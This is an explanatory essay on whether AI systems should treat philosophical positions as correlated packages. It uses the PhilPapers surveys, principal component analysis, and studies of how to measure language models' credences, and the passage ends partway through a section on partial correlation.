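# Should AI systems treat contested philosophical positions as correlated packages?

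## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Philosophers' views on different questions tend to be correlated. In the PhilPapers surveys of the profession, for instance, atheists are more likely than theists to accept physicalism, the view that everything that exists is physical. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, regularly answer questions on which philosophers disagree in this patterned way. A developer can keep a model's uncertainty about each position separate or link the positions, so that more confidence in one raises or lowers confidence in the others. The choice affects the model's answers and any decision that rests on more than one of the positions.

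Suppose a user asks a model whether she would survive mind uploading, in which a machine scans her brain, destroys it and runs a copy of it as a computer program. In *Mind Uploading*, David Chalmers (2014) splits this into two questions, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be her. On consciousness, biological theorists hold that only living systems can have experiences, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. On personal identity, some theorists require the brain or the organism to survive, while others require only psychological continuity, meaning that memories and other mental states carry over in the right way. Physicalism also matters, because anyone who believes in an immaterial soul has a reason to doubt that a brain scan would capture it. The model needs a view on consciousness, personal identity and physicalism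 to give the user one answer.

### Credence, joint credence and conditional credence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose the model has a credence of 0.6 that an upload would be conscious and a credence of 0.5 that psychological continuity is enough for survival. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the user survives if both claims are true and otherwise dies. These two credences are compatible with any credence in her survival from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on how the two claims are correlated.

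A joint credence closes that gap, because it assigns a number to every combination of the claims. The numbers here are invented:

| | Continuity is enough | Continuity is not enough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upload is conscious** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Upload is not conscious** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model's credence in the user's survival is now 0.40. The table also gives conditional credences, which are credences in one claim assuming another is true. If the upload is conscious, the credence that continuity is enough is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. If the upload is not conscious, it is 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 0.25. If the claims were independent, both conditional credences would be 0.5 and the top left cell would hold 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. So a model with the same confidence in each separate claim would give the user a 30% chance of survival if it treated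 the claims as independent, and a 40% chance if it linked them as the table does.

### A fact about a population and a claim about reasons

The same table could describe a group of people. Among 100 philosophers, 40 might accept both claims, 20 only the one about consciousness, 10 only the one about continuity, and 30 neither. Knowing a philosopher's view on one question would then help in guessing their view on the other. The usual measure of this is the correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1. It equals the gap between the observed share who accept both claims and the share expected by chance (0.40 − 0.30), divided by a scaling factor, here √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5), which gives about 0.41.

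That number is a correlation between beliefs across people. Such a correlation does not entail dependence within one mind, which is the degree to which learning that one claim is true should change a single reasoner's credence in another.

Two claims can be correlated across a group even if nobody in it treats them as dependent. Suppose each of the 100 philosophers gives a credence of 0.9 to any claim they accept and 0.1 to any claim they reject, and treats the two claims as independent. A philosopher who accepts both then gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the pair, and if she learned for certain that uploads are conscious, she would leave her other credence at 0.9. The correlation r across the 100 philosophers is still 0.41. Claims can also be dependent for each person without being correlated across the group. If all 100 accepted the claim about consciousness, their views on it wouldn't vary, so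 there would be no correlation to find, even if each of them would abandon the claim about continuity on learning that uploads feel nothing.

However, averaging the 100 philosophers' joint credences cell by cell gives about 0.35 in the top left cell, where independence would give 0.29. The average links the two claims even though none of the philosophers does. This matters for AI systems because they are trained on text by people with many different views. Someone who has no idea which philosophers to trust might reasonably adopt something like that average, but whether they should depends on why the philosophers differ.

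Political scientists have used a similar distinction for sixty years. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Philip Converse (1964) defined "static constraint" as how well an observer can predict a person's other opinions from one of them, and "dynamic constraint" as the chance that a person who changed one opinion would see a need to change others. Dynamic constraint resembles dependence, but it describes people's actual psychological response to such a change rather than how they ought to respond.

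Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested whether changing people's views on one subject also changes their views on others. They gave people a newspaper opinion piece arguing for a libertarian position on one of four subjects (rail funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care or Wall Street) and then asked about all four. In one sample of 2,181 congressional staffers, journalists and others who follow politics closely, opinions on different subjects correlated at 0.22 on average. An article shifted its readers' views on its own subject by 0.22 standard deviations and their views on the other subjects by 0.01.

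The estimate for this group is imprecise, so spillover of about a quarter of the direct effect remains possible, though two larger samples of ordinary respondents also showed almost none. An article about Amtrak's finances may give a careful person no reason to think differently about banks. If so, the readers responded sensibly, and the 0.22 correlation was not a sign that they saw one subject as evidence about another.

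### Packages

A package is a set of positions on different questions that people hold or reject together more often than they would by chance. In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James described two. The "tender-minded" go by principles. They tend to be idealistic, optimistic, religious and dogmatic, and to believe that people have free will and that the world is fundamentally one. The "tough-minded" go by facts. They tend to be materialistic, pessimistic, irreligious, fatalistic and sceptical, and to see the world as many separate things.

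James thought temperament held each list together. He believed that it biases a philosopher more strongly than any of his objective premises, but goes unmentioned in debate because nobody accepts it as a reason. He called his selection of traits to some extent arbitrary, said that most people are mixtures, and put off the question of whether either list is coherent. That question is a good one, because some traits in the lists are much more clearly connected than others. A materialist has an obvious reason to be irreligious, since an immaterial God cannot exist if everything is matter, but it is much harder to say why someone who prefers facts to principles should expect things to turn out badly.

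Converse's explanation was social, whereas James's was psychological. Very few people construct wide-ranging systems of ideas. Everyone else receives them ready-made, in what he too called "packages", and learns which ideas go together without necessarily learning why. Converse used the Shakers to show how arbitrary a package can look from outside. They were a celibate sect with plain dress and communal property that kept apart from the secular world. They prized new technology, which a visitor who knew the Amish would expect them to shun, and built a forerunner of the washing machine.

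Individual philosophers also hold combinations of views that don't fit the usual packages. Chalmers rejects physicalism. He is a property dualist, who holds that consciousness involves fundamental properties over and above physical ones. Yet he thinks it very likely that a good enough upload of him to a computer would be conscious, and he leans, with some hesitation, towards the view that it would also be him. Someone who knew only that he rejects physicalism might expect him to deny that a computer could be conscious.

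### Three policies for a developer

A developer could have the model treat every position as independent of the others. With the invented numbers, the user who asks about uploading would then get 0.30. This policy is simple to state and check, and it prevents the model from inferring a whole worldview from one opinion. But it also produces errors. A model with a credence of 0.5 in physicalism and 0.5 in immaterial souls would give 0.25 to both being true, even though they cannot both be true.

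Another policy is to copy the correlations found among philosophers. If the 100 imaginary philosophers were the evidence, the user would get 0.40. There are real figures for a related case, a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 67% of those who held a psychological view of identity counted this as survival, compared with 12% of those who held a biological view. Copying uses whatever experts have noticed, including connections nobody has written down yet, but it also picks up the effects of their temperaments and graduate training.

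The remaining policy is to link positions only where there is a reason to. The reason is clear for the teletransporter, which preserves memory and character but destroys the organism, because the two theories of identity disagree about which of these a person's survival depends on. Uploading is less clear. Chalmers points out that an exact twin would share his organisation, and so his kind of conscious experience, without being him. That argument weakens the link between "the upload is conscious" and "the upload is me". But he also considers gradual uploading, in which a machine replaces neurons one at a time while the person stays awake, and he treats the unbroken stream of consciousness in that case as very strong grounds for saying that the person continues. A model following this policy would therefore link the two claims closely for gradual replacement and more loosely for the scan that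 the user asked about. The policy requires someone to judge which arguments are good, and philosophers dispute that too.

### In what sense a model has credences

All of this assumes that a language model has credences to set. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about this assumption. Their semantic claim is that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. These researchers want honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that merely imitates a well-calibrated person. The metaphysical claim is that such credences plausibly exist, although the evidence is inconclusive. For example, researchers can train a separate small network to use a model's internal activations to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true, but this does not show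 that the model represents degrees of confidence. The epistemic claim, which is the most troubling in practice, is that even if models have credences, the standard ways of measuring them may fail to track them.

Keeling and Street examine three of these methods. One is to ask the model for a number, but a model generates text by random weighted sampling, so it could have given a different number. Another is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 95 runs in 100 name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, the sampled confidence is about 0.95. That frequency varies with settings that the user controls. Keeling and Street think there are neutral settings, but they know of no account of why the frequency should match a credence. The mismatch could be severe on philosophical questions, because a reasoner with a credence of 0.6 in physicalism might well pick physicalism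 every time if asked a hundred times to choose a side.

The last method reads the probability the model assigns to a particular next token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer, such as "Yes". These probabilities attach to words rather than propositions, so they are not credences. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, and there is no obvious way to merge a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the results.

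These methods give very different results in practice. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence on the same items. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed in five small open models and changed only the text before it. Average token confidence was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which asked for an answer and its probability.

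Models look more consistent when they are stronger and when the test includes what they do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out responses correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the same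 choice as a bet.

This lets us define a model's "credence" as the number that best predicts both its answers and its choices, whether or not there is a mental state behind it. The number is somewhat unstable. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder tested for this, about half the variation in stated probabilities on a given case came from the reasoning the model happened to generate before answering. Their cases were single yes-or-no questions of fact, and none were philosophical.

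Treating positions as a package requires credences that fit together, as well as a sensible credence for each claim. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that attributing beliefs to a model requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The evidence is weakest for coherence. Two claims can be true or false in four combinations, and a model's credences in those combinations must add up to 1. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models how confident they were in each of four mutually exclusive answers to a multiple-choice question, the average totals ran from roughly 135% to 315%, depending on the method and on whether the user or the model had supplied the answer. Anyone auditing a model's views on uploading would have to ask about all four combinations and check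 the total before inferring that the model treats the claims as dependent.

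## Reading the survey evidence on how philosophers' views cluster

A developer who wants to link a model's philosophical positions, whether by copying philosophers or by looking for good reasons, needs to know which views philosophers tend to hold together and how strongly those views correlate. Most of the evidence comes from two surveys that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. Both surveys found many correlations, some of them strong, but a few of a philosopher's answers don't reliably predict most of the others.

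### The two surveys

Bourget and Chalmers ran the first survey in late 2009 and reported it in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013). They invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments, chosen mostly from a ranking. Of these departments, 62 were in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom. The survey had 30 questions, and 931 people (47%) completed it. Each question named two to four positions without defining them, as in "God: theism or atheism?". Respondents could accept a position, lean towards it, or choose another response, such as accepting both positions, being undecided, or finding the question too unclear to answer.

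The second survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), ran in October and November 2020. It targeted a much wider group of 7,685 people, made up of faculty in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. It repeated the original 30 questions and added 70 more. Everyone answered 40 main questions and a random ten of the 60 additional ones, which were often more specialised. Respondents could then answer the rest, and 925 people answered all 100.

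### From answers to correlations

To calculate correlations, Bourget and Chalmers turned each answer into a number. Accepting a position scores 2, leaning towards it 1, a neutral answer 0, leaning against it −1 and rejecting it −2. A firm atheist who leans towards physicalism therefore scores −2 on theism and 1 on physicalism. The correlation r means the same as in the yes-or-no case, except that it also reflects strength of commitment.

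In the table below, naturalism is roughly the view that philosophy should rely on the methods and findings of science. Moral realism holds that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, and cognitivism holds that moral judgments express beliefs, which can be true or false. Platonism holds that abstract objects such as numbers exist. The 2020 figures are from Bourget and Chalmers, and the 2009 figures are from PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*.

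| Position | Position | r in 2020 | r in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dualism about consciousness | Physicalism | −0.69 | not asked |
| Naturalism | Physicalism | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Moral realism | Cognitivism | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Theism | Physicalism | −0.52 | −0.39 |
| Platonism | Moral realism | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Capitalism | Biological view of race | 0.37 | not asked |

Some of these pairs consist of nearly the same question, so their correlations mostly show that respondents understood the questions. For example, dualists such as Chalmers reject physicalism by definition. The strongest correlation in the 2020 list, 0.72, is similar, linking theism with the view that design explains why the constants of physics are suitable for life.

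Moral realism implies cognitivism, but not the other way around. A realist has to be a cognitivist because realism requires that moral judgments can be true. A cognitivist, however, can be an error theorist, who thinks that people making moral judgments are trying to describe moral facts and always fail because there are none.

Naturalism and physicalism are different claims, one about how to do philosophy and the other about what exists. But the survey did not define "naturalism", and a respondent who took it to mean that nature is all there is would have been answering almost the same question twice. In 2009, nearly one in ten respondents said the naturalism question was too unclear to answer. Some of the 0.62 correlation may therefore come from the wording.

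The last two rows have the same correlation, but one pair of views seems easier to connect by argument than the other. A philosopher who believes in numbers, which nobody can see or touch, lacks one common reason to doubt that there are moral facts. It is much harder to find an argument from the merits of capitalism to a biological account of race. Explaining why two views correlate takes evidence beyond the size of the correlation.

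### How strong a correlation of 0.2 or 0.5 is

Bourget and Chalmers use an example from the 2009 survey to show what a correlation of 0.2 looks like. Among philosophers who rejected cognitivism about moral judgment, 70% were naturalists, compared with 52% of those who accepted it. The difference is noticeable, but anyone who guessed whether a philosopher was a naturalist from her view on cognitivism would often be wrong.

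If two yes-or-no questions each divide people evenly, the share who accept both positions or reject both is (1 + r) ÷ 2, where r is the correlation between the answers. That share is 50% with no correlation, 60% at a correlation of 0.2, and 81% at 0.62.

When answers to a question split unevenly, the strongest possible correlation can fall short of ±1. Leaving aside "other" answers, about 22% of the 2020 respondents were theists and 38% rejected physicalism. Even if every theist rejected physicalism, many atheists would too, so the yes-or-no correlation between theism and physicalism would only reach about −0.68. The observed −0.52 is therefore closer to its maximum than a comparison with −1 suggests.

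The same example shows that one view can predict another better than the reverse, which r does not capture. If every theist rejected physicalism, learning that someone was a theist would tell us that she rejected physicalism, but learning that she rejected physicalism would only raise the chance that she was a theist to about 58% (22 ÷ 38). Because r has the same value in both directions, it cannot replace the two conditional credences that a model would need.

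Most pairs of views are much more weakly correlated than those in the table. The 2009 survey had 2,023 pairs of answers to compare, and the correlation falls to 0.24 by the fiftieth pair on the published list. In the 2020 survey, no pair with a correlation of 0.35 or more involves vagueness or Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. Statistical significance doesn't help much in identifying the pairs that matter, because with 931 respondents even a correlation of 0.107 is significant at the 0.001 level.

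A survey can also create correlations if people adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. This seems to happen with two cases about a runaway trolley. In one, a bystander can save five people by switching the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save them is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. In 2020, the share who would switch was 89% in one order of the questions and 78% in the other. But Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions, including personal identity with the teletransporter, and found no significant order effects after correcting for the number of tests. Most of the correlations are therefore unlikely to come from respondents adjusting their answers to be consistent.

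### Principal component analysis

A hundred questions form thousands of pairs, too many to examine one at a time. Principal component analysis summarises them with a few scales that capture as much of the variation between respondents as possible.

The method starts with a table with one row per respondent and one column per question. It rescales each column so that the scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). It then gives each question a weight and adds up each respondent's weighted scores to get a single total. The first principal component is the set of weights that makes these totals vary most between respondents. The squares of the weights must sum to 1, because otherwise the totals could be made to vary more just by increasing the weights. Each later component is the set of weights whose totals vary most while being uncorrelated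 with the totals from all earlier components.

Naturalism and physicalism have a correlation of 0.62. In an analysis of these two columns alone, the combined variance is 2. The first component weights the two equally, so it is a scale that runs from rejecting both views to accepting both. Its variance is 1 + 0.62 = 1.62, which is 81% of the total. The second component measures how far a person's two answers differ and accounts for the other 19%. If the answers were uncorrelated, each component would account for 50%.

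That last figure matters because a component always accounts for some of the variation, even when the answers are unrelated. This baseline is 50% for two questions and roughly 1% for about 100.

Bourget and Chalmers applied the method to 101 variables from the 2020 survey, about one for each question. The first component accounted for 12.3% of the variance and the second for 8.8%. The next four accounted for 4.9%, 4.1%, 3.3% and 2.8%, before the figure dropped to 1.4%. The first six are well above the 1% baseline, so the answers have real structure, but it is modest, since these components together leave almost two-thirds of the variance unexplained. If every pair of answers had the same correlation, a correlation of only about 0.11 would produce a first component of 12.3%.

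The first component combines realism, especially about morality, with rationalism, the view that reason can provide knowledge that doesn't rest on experience. The second is harder to name, and Bourget and Chalmers tentatively describe it as a science-friendly outlook.

Both components are scales on which every respondent has a position, not groups of people. A scale can account for a lot of variance even if most people are near the middle and only a few are at the ends, so a large first component would not show that philosophers divide into two camps.

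### Predicting answers from other answers

In a second analysis, Bourget and Chalmers measured how much of the variance in the other 100 variables a single answer could explain. This is closer to what a model does when it infers a user's views from a few remarks. The best predictors, theism and physicalism, each explained 3.5%, which corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.19 (the square root of 0.035).

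They then added predictors one at a time, starting with theism and then choosing whichever answer explained the most extra variance. Moral realism raised the variance explained to 5.5%, and belief in a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't depend on experience) raised it to 6.6%. With ten answers, the total was 11.9%. Physicalism is not among the ten, presumably because theism already explained most of the variance that physicalism could. The ninth answer was that a person survives mind uploading, which explains some variance that views on God and morality do not.

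Ten answers explain less of the variance than the first component does alone. The component has an advantage because its weights draw on all 101 variables, including the ones it then explains. Someone who knows only ten of a philosopher's answers has to predict the rest without seeing them, and on average about 88% of the variance remains unexplained. Some predictions are much better than others. For example, theism predicts a philosopher's view of cosmic design very well but her view of vagueness poorly.

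Bourget and Chalmers also arranged the answers in a tree diagram. They defined the distance between two answers as 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation, so strongly opposed views count as close. The procedure joins the closest answers first, then repeatedly joins the groups with the smallest average distance between their members. A dotted line marks an average distance of 0.8, which is an average absolute correlation of 0.2.

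Small groups appear below the line. For example, the view that a person survives teletransportation and the view that a person survives uploading correlate at 0.65. Theism, abortion, naturalism and physicalism also appear next to one another. But Bourget and Chalmers found no large clusters of closely related views. The tree groups answers, so it doesn't directly test whether philosophers form schools, although a school that agreed on dozens of questions would normally produce a large cluster.

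### The factors named in 2009

The 2009 analysis looks tidier. Bourget and Chalmers used 30 answers, one per question, and kept seven components. They then rotated the components, redistributing the explained variance so that each component depended heavily on a few answers and little on the others. Rotation makes components easier to name, and they gave five of them informal names. The numbers in the table are loadings, which are correlations between an answer and the component.

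| Component | Main answers and their loadings |
|---|---|
| Anti-naturalism | Free will exists and is incompatible with determinism (0.66), non-physicalism (0.63), theism (0.63), non-naturalism (0.57) |
| Objectivism/Platonism | Cognitivism (0.74), moral realism (0.72), objective aesthetic value (0.66), Platonism (0.38) |
| Rationalism | A priori knowledge exists (0.79), some truths hold by meaning alone (0.72), rationalism (0.57) |
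| Anti-realism | Truth depends on what can be known (0.65), scientific anti-realism (0.60), idealism or scepticism about the external world (0.53) |
| Externalism | The content of thoughts depends on the thinker's surroundings (0.66), justification can depend on facts outside the thinker's perspective (0.64) |

These five components appeared under several methods of analysis. The sixth and seventh varied with the method and were harder to interpret. The sixth grouped deontology (an ethics of duties and constraints), refusing to switch the trolley, the A-theory of time (on which the present is objectively special), and the view that the teletransporter kills its user. Deontology is obviously connected to refusing to switch, but it is unclear how either relates to the other two views.

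Bourget and Chalmers concluded that philosophical views "tend to come in packages" and that five issues appear to determine much of a philosopher's position on the survey. The second claim is too strong, because the five named components accounted for about 34% of the variance, and five components would account for about 17% even if the 30 answers were uncorrelated.

The 2009 result also counts against a single package that covers all of philosophy. The rotated components are uncorrelated, so a philosopher's score for anti-naturalism doesn't help predict her score for rationalism. Five separate scales allow 32 combinations of high and low scores, rather than the two that a pair of rival worldviews would allow.

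The 2009 and 2020 components are difficult to compare because the 2009 components were rotated and the two surveys had different questions. The published 2020 components mix moral realism and rationalism, which the 2009 analysis separated, but this difference is not evidence that the way philosophers' views cluster changed between the surveys.

### How the questions and missing answers affect the components

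The components depend on which questions the survey asked. The 2020 survey asked about abstract objects and also about properties, propositions and possible worlds, all of which bear on whether abstract things exist. Each extra question of this kind increases the variance that a scale from Platonism to its opposite can explain, even if nobody's beliefs change. Bourget and Chalmers warn about this in both papers. In the 2009 survey, they each included one "pet question" from their own research. One was about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to humans but have no consciousness. The view that zombies are possible loaded on anti-naturalism at 0.47.

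An essay in The Point criticizing the 2020 survey uses the old joke about someone who searches in the wrong place because the light is better there. The survey is open to this complaint because its designers needed questions that were familiar to many respondents and worked in a multiple-choice format. The standard combinations of views may well be best known in familiar debates.

Missing answers are another problem for the 2020 components. Principal component analysis needs a complete table, but only about 62% of respondents saw a typical additional question, and some of those skipped it or said they weren't familiar with the issue. Only 429 of the 1,785 respondents gave any other answer on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability. Bourget and Chalmers filled the gaps with software that estimates missing values from patterns in the rest of the data. Estimated answers tend to follow those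 patterns more closely than real ones do, so the 12.3% and 8.8% may be somewhat too high. The 11.9% may also be too high, because the regressions used the same variables.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for PhilPapers Survey 2020* describes a file of survey responses, released with PhilPapers' permission for non-commercial use. A developer or researcher could use the file to check which components remain after dropping near-duplicate questions or analysing only the 40 questions that everyone answered.

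### Why the correlations differ between 2009 and 2020

The correlation between theism and physicalism was −0.39 in 2009 and −0.52 in 2020. Seven of the ten strongest correlations from 2009 were stronger in 2020, on subjects as different as aesthetics and free will, which suggests that the change reflects something general about the two surveys rather than greater polarisation over religion and the mind in particular.

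The scoring is one possible explanation for the change. In 2009, respondents who said they were not familiar enough with an issue scored 0 on it, as if they were neutral, and such zeros weaken correlations. On the nature of time, 31% of respondents gave that answer. Very few did so on God or the mind, so the scoring can't explain much of the change in the correlation between those two.

The wider survey population is a better explanation. Theists made up 15% of respondents in 2009 and 19% in 2020, but only 12.5% in the 2020 departments comparable to the original ones. So the increase came from the departments that the first survey had left out. A larger share of theists makes the correlation somewhat stronger even if theists and atheists differ over physicalism as much as before. But on a rough calculation that treats each answer as yes or no, returning to the 2009 shares would only lower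 the correlation from 0.52 to about 0.49. The rest of its rise may reflect a stronger connection between the two views among the philosophers whom the second survey added.

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* warns against comparing its main 2020 percentages with those from 2009, because the two surveys differ in population and method. The same caution is sensible for correlations, since choosing to build a correlation of −0.52 into a model instead of −0.39 is partly a choice about which philosophers to copy.

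### Selection bias

Neither survey used a random sample of the world's philosophers. In 2020, 80% of respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy that dominates English-speaking departments, and 56% worked in the United States. The survey included no questions from non-Western traditions. These limits could greatly affect which views appear to go together. Many Buddhist philosophers, for example, reject both a creator god and physicalism, so a survey with more of them would probably find a weaker link between atheism and physicalism.

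Even within the 2020 target group, some people were more likely to respond than others. Philosophers who publish mainly in metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented by about half, while those who write mainly on particular philosophical traditions were under-represented by about half. Women were also under-represented. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the percentages to correct for specialism and gender, and most moved by less than three points. The largest change was in the share who think true contradictions are impossible, which fell from 54% to 45%. These corrections apply only to the popularity of single views, so they don't show how a more representative sample would change the correlations. They also can't correct for unmeasured differences.

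The additional questions have their own bias, because much of the data on them comes from people who chose to continue past the required 50. Bourget and Chalmers call this enthusiast bias, and they correct single percentages by using only the compulsory answers. This correction is nearly useless for a correlation between two additional questions, because with ten questions drawn at random from 60, only about 45 of the 1,785 respondents would have had any given pair on their compulsory list. Such correlations, like the 0.46 between the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and a multiverse explanation of why the universe suits life, therefore come almost entirely from volunteers.

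### Whether individual philosophers change their views

Some philosophers took both surveys. If they had changed their minds often, researchers could see whether a change on one question tended to come with a change on another. That would come closer to measuring Converse's dynamic constraint than a correlation at a single moment does.

The published results compare this group's overall answers in the two years. PhilPapers measures change by "swing", which is how much a position gained or lost relative to the average for all positions on the same question. Most swings among these philosophers were below 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.9 points, towards not switching the trolley. Theism went from 10.1% to 10.7% and physicalism from 61.1% to 59.3%. Bourget and Chalmers take this to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views.

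Swings are weaker evidence of how many philosophers changed their views than they look, because they are net figures. If 30 philosophers gave up physicalism and 30 others adopted it, the swing would be zero. A swing can also overstate how many people switched. Non-classical logic had a swing of 4.8 points in its favour, but support for it rose only from 13.6% to 15.1%. Most of the swing came from classical logic, which fell from 52.5% to 44.5% as more people gave answers outside the two main options. The second survey made it easier to endorse several options at once, and the comparison leaves those answers out.

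These figures show that the group's balance of opinion was fairly stable. They don't show how many individuals changed their minds, or whether those who gave up theism, say, became more likely to accept physicalism. To find out, a researcher would have to compare each person's answers across surveys.

### How many philosophers hold a whole package

Correlations between pairs of views can make a package look more common than it is, because each additional view is another point on which a philosopher can depart from it. Theism, physicalism, naturalism and libertarian free will (the view that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism) form one of the most strongly correlated groups in the 2020 survey. Their six pairwise correlations average 0.48 in absolute value.

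If philosophers were split into two equally large camps, one naturalist and one anti-naturalist, and each took her camp's side on each of the four questions with probability 0.85, independently of her other answers, the correlations would be about 0.49, close to the real ones. Yet only 52% of these philosophers (0.85⁴) would side with their camp on all four questions. That is far more than the 12.5% who would line up on one side or the other by chance if the questions were unrelated, but almost half would still disagree with their camp on at least one question.

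Longer packages are much rarer. With ten questions and a probability of 0.72, each pair correlates at about 0.19, similar to the typical correlation between theism and the other answers in the survey, but only about 4% of the philosophers hold a complete package. In the real surveys the positions are not evenly split and many people choose "other", so the shares would differ, but complete packages would still become rarer as questions were added.

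A user's physicalism is good evidence that they are also a naturalist. It is weaker evidence that they accept consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, because the two positions correlated at only 0.25 in the 2009 survey. A model that also predicted the user's views on free will, abortion and uploading would probably get at least one of them wrong.

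## Sorting correlations by what produces them

A developer who wants a model to link positions only where there is a reason to must treat a correlation that reflects an argument differently from an equally strong one that reflects politics. Correlations between philosophers' views have six main sources: the meaning of the claims, evidence that one claim gives for another, a shared method or standard of evidence, shared teachers and habits of trust, temperament or politics, and self-selection into a specialism. Meaning, evidence and method can give a single reasoner grounds for linking confidence in one position to confidence in another, whereas teachers, temperament, politics and choice of specialism can produce the same correlation across people without giving anyone such grounds.

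### A procedure for one pair of views

The developer first checks whether the correlation comes from what the two claims mean, because this requires no data. The developer writes out the four combinations of accepting and rejecting the claims and looks for contradictions. A contradictory combination gets a credence of 0, however many philosophers accept it. This check has to use the exact wording of the survey questions, since a short label such as "physicalism" can cover several claims.

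Next, the developer supposes that one claim is true and asks whether that is a reason to change the credence in the other. The developer should be able to state the argument without mentioning who believes what. Agreement on the inference from people on both sides is a good sign. For example, an atheist can agree that God's existence would make other immaterial minds more likely.

Some claims have no direct bearing on each other but depend on the same method. A philosopher who distrusts intuitions about imaginary cases will discount arguments about both zombies and runaway trolleys. If she became certain that such intuitions were reliable, learning the truth about zombies would give her no further reason to change her mind about trolleys. A model should therefore link both claims to a claim about the method, but not directly to each other.

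If views spread through teaching and trust, which ones end up together is partly an accident. Communities with little contact would then combine them differently, whereas a good argument should favor the same combination everywhere. The 2020 PhilPapers survey allows a rough check, because it recorded where respondents took their doctorates. The strongest published correlation between region of doctorate and a philosophical view is only 0.20, between British doctorates and the view that knowledge can't be analyzed in simpler terms. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of that view, taught at Oxford for more than 20 years, so the influence of teachers is a plausible explanation. But region is a crude proxy for individual teachers.

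Testing whether temperament, politics or specialism produces a correlation requires information about the people who hold the positions. The test is whether the correlation shrinks among people who are alike in the relevant respect. For a specialism, it also helps to know what its members believed before they entered it. Several sources can contribute to one correlation, so finding one does not rule out others.

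### Five pairs from the survey

**Moral realism and cognitivism (0.60).** Whether moral realism entails cognitivism depends on whether quasi-realism counts as a form of realism, which is disputed. Simon Blackburn developed quasi-realism, the position that moral judgments express attitudes but that people can still properly speak of moral truths and facts. A developer therefore has to fix a definition of realism before assigning a credence of 0 to the combination of realism and non-cognitivism.

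**Naturalism and physicalism (0.62).** Apart from a possible overlap in wording, the most likely source of this correlation is a shared method. Someone who relies on science to decide what exists will notice that scientists have explained a great deal in physical terms without needing to posit souls. But Chalmers has called his dualism "naturalistic" because he thinks consciousness obeys laws that science could discover. If he is right, relying on science does not commit anyone to physicalism, and the link should be weaker than the survey suggests.

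**Theism and physicalism (−0.52).** Physicalism about everything rules out an immaterial God, but the survey question was about the mind, and a theist can believe that human minds are physical. Peter van Inwagen, for example, is a Christian who thinks human beings are wholly material. Theism can still be evidence against physicalism about human minds, because an immaterial God would show that minds need not be physical, though philosophers can reasonably disagree about how much God's nature would reveal about ours. Religious teaching probably contributes too, since many traditions combine belief in God with belief in a soul that survives death.

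**Platonism and moral realism (0.37).** Believing in numbers removes a common objection to moral facts, but this helps only realists who think those facts are non-natural. In 2020, 27% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral non-naturalism, while 32% favoured naturalist realism, which treats moral facts as part of the natural world and so gets little support from Platonism. Platonism and moral realism also both correlate with "heavyweight realism", the view that questions about what exists have objective and substantial answers, so a general attitude to such questions may explain part of the link.

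**Capitalism and a biological view of race (0.37).** Politics is the obvious candidate for what produces this correlation. Support for capitalism also correlates at 0.38 with wanting to preserve existing gender categories, and the economic and social questions seem to share little apart from their place in current political disputes. A philosopher who holds both views might instead attribute them to a standard of evidence, such as suspicion of explanations that appeal to social construction. The survey did not ask respondents to place themselves on a left–right scale, so its data cannot settle which explanation is right. It did record gender, and women were somewhat less likely to hold either view, but controlling for gender only lowers the correlation to about 0.35.

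### Holding a third view fixed

Partial correlation, the technique behind that last figure, tests whether a third variable accounts for the correlation between two answers. It measures how strongly the answers still correlate after removing what the third variable predicts about each.

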